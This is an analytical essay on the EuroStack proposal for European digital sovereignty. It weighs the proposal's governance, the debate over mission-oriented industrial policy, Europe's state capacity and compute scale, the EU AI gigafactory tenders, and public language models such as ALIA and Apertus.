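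Bria and colleagues also want the European Commission and the EIB to buy shares in critical companies, partly to prevent foreign takeovers. A small shareholding earns money but cannot normally stop a sale. Google bought the London AI company DeepMind in 2014 for a reported £400 million. With a 10% stake, the British government would have received £40 million and still lost the company. To keep it, the government would have needed a veto over the sale, which might have deterred other investors.

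### Who could overrule whom?

A steering committee would set EuroStack's direction, meet every three months and approve its major policies. Its members would come from EU institutions, member states, industry, universities and civil society. The committee would appoint a Chief EuroStack Officer to run daily operations, with a programme office and an advisory board. Bria and colleagues say they do not want more bureaucracy, but they also propose working groups, a rapid response team and a global partnerships office.

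Suppose the committee wants to fund an open model for hospitals, but the EIB considers it a bad investment and the French government would rather support Mistral. The committee could presumably overrule its chief officer, but the EIB answers to the member states that own it, and France controls its own budget. Unless the fund's rules gave the committee power over the money, it would probably lose the dispute.

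Industry's seats create another problem, since companies could help decide on funding and purchasing rules that benefit them. The plan's public progress reports and independent audits would help expose favouritism. Members should also have to stay out of decisions that affect their own companies.

For the longer term, Bria and colleagues propose an independent body modelled on the European Central Bank. This is an odd choice for a project whose goal is public control. The EU treaties forbid the bank to take instructions from governments, which is easier to defend because the bank has one main objective, stable prices. A EuroStack body would have to choose between openness, privacy, climate goals and competitiveness. Those are political decisions, and voters should be able to remove the people who make them.

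### Do missions work?

Henrekson, Sandström and Stenkula (2024) argue in *Seven reasons why mission-oriented innovation policies seldom work in practice* that politicians lack the knowledge to design missions well and that interest groups take over the missions. One of their examples is Brazil's attempt to revive its shipbuilding industry, where trade unions pressed for support for domestic suppliers that could not compete abroad.

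Mazzucato and Rodrik reply that a passive state is more likely to serve business, whereas attaching conditions to public support makes companies give something in return. Officials need close enough contact with companies to know what to ask for, and enough independence to refuse them. This argument is plausible, but some of their own cases show how hard that balance is to achieve. According to Vishnu Venugopalan, who reviewed the 2026 version of their paper, favouritism and in some cases organised crime compromised an Italian programme of regional subsidies. South Korea's support for heavy industry led to monopolies and repeated bailouts. Yet a 2026 World Bank report estimates that the Korean programme made the economy about 3% larger in the long run, so a policy can suffer from capture and still be worth its cost.

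The Swedish economists have a stronger argument about opportunity cost, the value of whatever else the money could have bought. They cite a review of 49 missions. Researchers had judged a third of them successful, but none of those judgments compared the cost with other uses of the money. Opportunity cost is a serious problem for EuroStack because Europe can get much of the benefit of AI by using American models. The case for the fund therefore has to rest on what it adds, such as protection against being cut off from those models, which is valuable but hard to price.

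The economists' other evidence is less conclusive. Their detailed case studies cover missions already known to have failed, so they show how missions fail but not how often. The economists also argue that missions cannot solve "wicked" social problems such as homelessness. Building a cloud is a more technical task, closer to the moon landing, although a cloud has to remain competitive year after year.

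The two sides have hardly debated each other. According to Henrekson, Sandström and Stenkula (2023), in *Moonshots and the New Industrial Policy*, Mazzucato dismissed the critics' earlier book as an attack on a "strawman" and promised a longer response, which had not appeared four months later. Her deputy at the IIPP, Rainer Kattel, who later reviewed the EuroStack report, called the book "intellectually embarrassing". Neither comment addresses cost.

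### Champions, public provision or more customers

Some of Bria's allies object to the choice of beneficiaries. Cecilia Rikap, the IIPP's head of research, contributed to the EuroStack report, which calls for the fund to foster "industrial champions". In *Reclaiming Digital Sovereignty* (2024), she and several co-authors called instead for a public-led digital stack. In an interview with Giussani, *Freeing Europe from Cloud Giants* (2026), she compares the cloud to a supermarket where Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent out software, models and data, and customers never get access to the code. By that reasoning, a European Amazon would have much the same power over its customers.

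Rikap's approach fits the idea of public AI better than a policy of supporting champions does. Governments would also have to do more, because they would run services as well as pay for them. Public ownership is not enough by itself, because a ministry can keep its code and decisions as secret as a company can.

The industry-led EuroStack group around the competition economist Cristina Caffarra puts more weight on finding customers. Caffarra organised a 2024 conference on digital independence with Bria and later reviewed the EuroStack report. On its website, the group calls for "industrial leadership", for connecting the technology Europe already has, and for a focus on adoption. This would be quicker and cheaper than building a new stack, since governments could redirect some of the money they already spend on cloud services. It would also do more for European suppliers than for public control,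 unless the contracts included conditions. For example, a hospital could choose a European cloud provider only if the provider lets it run open models and move its data elsewhere when the contract ends.

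## Can European governments build and run public AI?

Bria's plan depends on state capacity, the ability of public bodies to carry out what they decide. Sceptics doubt that European governments have enough of it to run AI. They argue that these governments cannot coordinate, cannot hire the right people, cannot afford enough compute and move too slowly. Some of these claims are much stronger than others.

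### Coordination

Germany and France launched Gaia-X in 2019 to make Europe less dependent on American cloud companies. No European provider could match Amazon or Microsoft on its own, so Gaia-X was meant to link many smaller ones through common standards, much like the federated cloud in the EuroStack plan. In *European Digital Independence*, Bria (2024) credits Gaia-X with only "limited success".

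Francesco Bonfiglio became chief executive of the Gaia-X association in 2020 and later contributed to the EuroStack report. In the AI Now Institute interview *Why Europe's Cloud Ambitions Have Failed*, he recalls that some members wanted a European version of Amazon's cloud, some a lobby to restrict American companies, and others a standards body with binding rules. Microsoft and Amazon joined too, because competition rules required the association to be open. Bonfiglio still thinks it was right to be open, and that the mistake was letting lobbies inside and outside the association weaken its requirements.

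His successor, Ulrich Ahle, says in Data Center Dynamics' *Gaia-X finds its role promoting transparency, trust and data sharing* that the real intention was to define rules, not to build a competitor to the American clouds. Since its two chief executives disagree about what Gaia-X was for, the organisation probably never settled the matter. It now focuses on data sharing and released the third version of its framework for trusted exchange in 2025, according to the European Commission's *Looking back at GAIA X Summit 2025* (2025).

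Bonfiglio also notes that European providers' share of the cloud market fell from 26% to 10% between 2017 and 2020. Most of that fall came before Gaia-X started work, so it explains why governments wanted the project but not how well it did. He is judging his own record, and he blames politicians and lobbyists more than managers. Still, his proposal to create two separate bodies, a think tank to write the standards and a company to develop and sell the services, is worth taking seriously. EuroStack's steering committee, with seats for industry and authority over the whole programme, could easily repeat the original mistake.

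Bria acknowledges in her 2026 brief that the coordination her plan needs does not yet exist. She proposes a unit in the European Commission, a task force at the European Council and a board modelled on the one for semiconductors. These three new bodies may well need someone to coordinate them, and the semiconductor board is not an encouraging model, because a board can do little when others control the money. The European Court of Auditors found in 2025 that the Commission controlled only about 5% of the €86 billion expected under the EU's Chips Act, and that Europe was very unlikely to reach its 2030 target for chip production.

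Bria and colleagues answer with examples from the pandemic, when the EU bought vaccines jointly despite its limited powers over health. The auditors' 2022 review broadly supports them. The Commission signed contracts worth about €71 billion for up to 4.6 billion doses, although it began negotiating later than Britain and the United States. European governments can therefore place a very large joint order, and that experience is useful for buying chips or cloud services. It is less relevant to running an AI service, because companies made the vaccines and each government organised its own vaccinations.

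The report also mentions a "unified COVID app" that the EU introduced within three months. This is probably the EU Digital COVID Certificate of 2021. Countries kept their own apps, and the EU supplied a common format and a gateway that let a French app check a Polish certificate. The certificate is a better precedent for public AI than the vaccines, because governments had to share only one small component with a fixed purpose. Creating a common interface that lets hospitals switch between models would be a similar task, whereas building a whole stack would be closer to Gaia-X.

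### Skills and pay

Bria writes in the 2026 brief that American technology companies offer pay "that public institutions cannot match". At the top of the market, the gap is very large. Sam Altman of OpenAI said in 2025 that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. By comparison, Germany's Sovereign Tech Fund, which pays for the upkeep of open-source software, had €17 million for all of 2024.

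But those offers go to the few people who can design the most advanced models. A public AI service mainly needs engineers who can run, protect and fix its systems. Two hundred engineers at €150,000 each would cost €30 million a year, or 0.1% of what EuroStack's fund would spend in an average year. Europe has the money to hire them. Civil service pay scales and slow recruitment are bigger obstacles.

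France has shown that a government can get past these obstacles. Its digital directorate, DINUM, develops La Suite, a set of open-source office tools, by releasing early versions and improving them with users. Bria and colleagues argue that this way of working matters as much as the budget, and they report that about 300,000 public servants used the tools every day by early 2025. La Suite is the best evidence in their report that a European state can run software at scale, although shared documents need far less computing power than a large language model.

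Bria's remedies are mostly long-term. She wants schools to teach computational thinking, universities to train more specialists and immigration rules to attract foreign talent. A ten-year-old who starts these lessons in 2027 would finish a master's degree in about 2040, so immigration is the only one of the three that could help soon.

Bria and colleagues also propose a European agency modelled on SPRIND, Germany's Federal Agency for Disruptive Innovation, which funds risky projects that could create new markets. They praise SPRIND's long-term funding and rapid decisions, but its founding director and one of its innovation managers reviewed the report, so this praise is not entirely independent. SPRIND's early years were also less smooth than they imply. Germany founded the agency in 2019 and had to pass a law in 2023 to free it from some of the government's budget and supervision rules.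 A European agency would need that freedom from the start, and getting it would be harder because the agency would answer to many governments.

A more basic mismatch is that SPRIND pays outside teams to invent things and does not keep public services running. A European SPRIND might fund a better model for summarising patient notes, but somebody else would have to operate it for the next ten years, and DINUM is a closer match for that job.

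### Scale

The EuroStack report compared €750 million for AI Factories, the computing centres built around EuroHPC's supercomputers, with $100 billion for American data centre projects, a gap of about 130 to 1. Bria and colleagues advised against trying to match the American spending, which they called neither sustainable nor prudent.

Both sides have since raised their figures. The EU and participating countries have committed more than €2.6 billion to the AI Factories and their smaller partner sites, according to EU Reporter's *Artificial intelligence*, and the planned gigafactories have a headline budget of €30 billion. Bria's 2026 brief puts Stargate, the American infrastructure programme, at $500 billion. By those two headline figures, the gap has narrowed to about 15 to 1. But Stargate is only one American programme, and Amazon told investors in February 2026 that it alone planned to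 spend about $200 billion that year, most of it on its cloud business.

Bria and colleagues cite Europe's supercomputers as counter-evidence. The EU had no machine in the world's top ten in 2016 and three by the time of their report, but only two of those were EuroHPC machines. The third, HPC6, belongs to the Italian energy company Eni. By November 2026, EuroHPC had one machine in the top ten, JUPITER in Germany, which ranked fifth (EuroHPC JU, *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings*, 2026). A second machine of the same class, Alice Recoque, should arrive in 2027.

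JUPITER shows that European governments can jointly buy and operate a complex machine. Its supercomputer ranking is a poor guide to AI capacity, because the ranking is based on high-precision arithmetic of the kind used in physics simulations, and most companies do not enter their AI clusters. JUPITER has about 24,000 Nvidia chips, whereas the smallest planned gigafactory would have 75,000.

### What DeepSeek's $5.6 million paid for

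The gap in spending would matter much less if a good model cost only a few million dollars. Bria and colleagues write that DeepSeek trained its R1 model on about 2,000 Nvidia H800 chips over 55 days for around $5.6 million, compared with an estimated $100 million for the model behind ChatGPT.

The published figure of $5.6 million is roughly the cost of renting the chips for one successful training run. Running 2,000 chips for 55 days takes 2,000 × 55 × 24 = 2.64 million chip-hours, which comes to about $5.3 million at the rental price DeepSeek assumed, $2 an hour. The figure is for V3, the model from which DeepSeek developed R1, not R1 itself.

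DeepSeek stated in its technical report on V3 that the sum excluded earlier research and experiments. Ten trial runs at a tenth of the full size, for example, would double the bill. The figure also leaves out salaries, data and the price of the chips. At a plausible $30,000 each, 2,000 chips would cost $60 million, not including a building or electricity.

Even with these costs added, DeepSeek was impressively efficient, and Bria's claim that efficiency can partly offset a shortage of chips is fair. But DeepSeek published its methods, so an American laboratory with fifty times as many chips can use them too. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. Cheaper training also doesn't remove the cost of serving users, which grows with every question they ask.

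The EuroStack report describes a less encouraging case, the German company Aleph Alpha, which secured more than $500 million but later shifted from developing its own language models to helping organisations use existing ones. The case suggests that a few hundred million dollars is not enough to win a lasting place among the leading developers, though money was clearly not the company's only difficulty.

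The claim about scale is therefore a strong objection to a European flagship model but a weak one to smaller, specialised models. A hospital's summarising tool, for example, needs a model that is good enough and available at all hours, even if it isn't the world's best.

### Speed and private money

Since the EuroStack report appeared, the EU has expanded the AI Factories and started the much larger gigafactory programme. In July 2026 it invited companies to bid for up to seven gigafactories. The two programmes differ in almost every respect:

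| | AI Factories | AI gigafactories |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Over €2.6 billion from the EU and participating countries | €30 billion planned, two-thirds of it private |
| Status | 19 funded, several using supercomputers already in operation | None built; planned to open by mid-2028 |
| Ownership | EuroHPC and the host countries own most of the machines | Industrial consortia build and operate the sites |
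| Access | Researchers, public bodies and companies apply for time, with support for start-ups | Governments buy some of the computing time for chosen users |
| Chips | Mostly Nvidia and AMD | Probably American |

The gigafactories would be large by European standards. Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) lists four sites with at least 75,000 chips each and three with at least 100,000 each, for a total of at least 600,000. *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* (Stan, 2026) describes a 100,000-chip site as about four times more powerful than the EU's largest current data centres.

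Most of the money for the €30 billion programme is still uncertain. The public share could reach €10 billion, but Open Future found only about €1 billion in firm EU commitments. Member states should match that, which would bring the reasonably secure public money to about €2 billion. Any further EU money depends on the next long-term budget, which begins in 2028.

Bria and colleagues suggest that €2 billion of public money might attract the rest of the gigafactories' funding. They do so when praising the European Fund for Strategic Investments, an earlier EU fund that they credit with generating over €500 billion. If no more public money arrived, the gigafactories would need almost exactly the same ratio of total to public money as that fund, about 15 to 1.

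In 2019 the European Court of Auditors accepted that the fund had raised a lot of finance, but found that some reported figures overstated the additional investment. Part of the support had replaced other EU or European Investment Bank finance, and part had gone to projects that could have found money elsewhere. The €500 billion is therefore better evidence of how much the supported projects cost than of how much investment the fund added.

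The type of project matters as well. Much of the fund's public contribution was a guarantee against losses, which suits projects that can repay their loans, such as toll roads and power lines. A gigafactory can also sell its product, so a guarantee might help there, but it would do little for open models and data commons.

Private money also affects who controls the gigafactories. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) reports that the tender describes a "predominantly industrial, market-driven model". EuroHPC and participating states will buy computing time from the consortia, according to EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026). Eighteen member states have signed up to buy jointly, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission launches call for tenders to create several AI Gigafactories*. The public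 would get some access, and some influence as a large customer, but much less control than it has over JUPITER.

The Commission has also signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to secure hardware for the sites, according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *EU AI Gigafactories call open until 12 November*. If Washington banned new sales, chips already in a European data centre would normally keep working, but operators would struggle to replace or upgrade them. The gigafactories would therefore make Europe less dependent on American clouds, but it would still need American technology.

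The timetable for the gigafactories has already slipped. Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reports that the Commission moved the bid deadline from November 12 to December 3, 2026, after receiving no bids. Companies often submit large bids at the last moment, so the lack of early offers proves little by itself. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026), updated again in November, now gives two dates, December 3, 2026, and February 4, 2027. Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026) reported in July that the goal was to open the gigafactories by mid-2028, which looks optimistic.

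In 2024, Elon Musk's company xAI installed 100,000 Nvidia chips in Memphis in about four months. It saved time partly by using gas turbines that environmental groups say lacked the necessary permits. Europe has good reasons not to copy that, but even a careful process need not take more than three years from announcement to opening.

New laws will not be quick either. The Commission's Tech Sovereignty Package of June 2026 includes proposals that need the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states, and the AI Act took more than three years to get from proposal to law. Of the four claims, the EU's recent record most clearly supports the one about slowness. Delay most hurts Europe's chances of catching up with the leading laboratories, but a backup that the US government cannot switch off would still be worth having in 2029.

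### Public models already in use

Public laboratories in Europe have already trained several models. The Barcelona Supercomputing Center used its own supercomputer to train ALIA-40B, a 40-billion-parameter model that covers Spain's official languages and many other European ones. In January 2025 the Spanish government announced two pilots for the ALIA programme: an internal assistant for the tax agency and a tool to help family doctors detect heart failure.

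Two public universities and the national supercomputing centre in Switzerland, which is outside the EU, released Apertus in September 2025. They developed the model in versions with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and published the weights, the code and a full account of the data. OpenEuroLLM, the consortium behind Prelude 9B, has a budget of about €37 million and took almost two years to produce that model. Prelude is too new to have a record of use.

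None of these models competes with the leading American ones. Apertus's developers reported results close to those of Llama 3.1, an open model Meta had released more than a year earlier, and the best closed models were already well ahead of both. The comparison matters most for difficult work such as advanced programming or research. For sorting letters, translating forms or summarising notes, a public body would learn more from testing the models on its own documents, in its own language.

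Small models are also much easier to run. At the usual two bytes per parameter, Prelude's 9 billion parameters take up 18 gigabytes of memory and fit on a single good graphics card. The large version of Apertus needs 140 gigabytes, which requires at least two specialised data-centre chips. A regional hospital could run Prelude on its own premises, but would probably want a cloud provider for the large Apertus.

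The harder part is keeping a service available for years. Swisscom, a telecoms company majority-owned by the Swiss government, offers Apertus to its business customers. A non-profit project uses donated computing time to give the general public access. Donations are a reasonable way to let people try a model, but a hospital would need someone to pay for permanent capacity, provide support when the service fails and replace the model when it becomes outdated.
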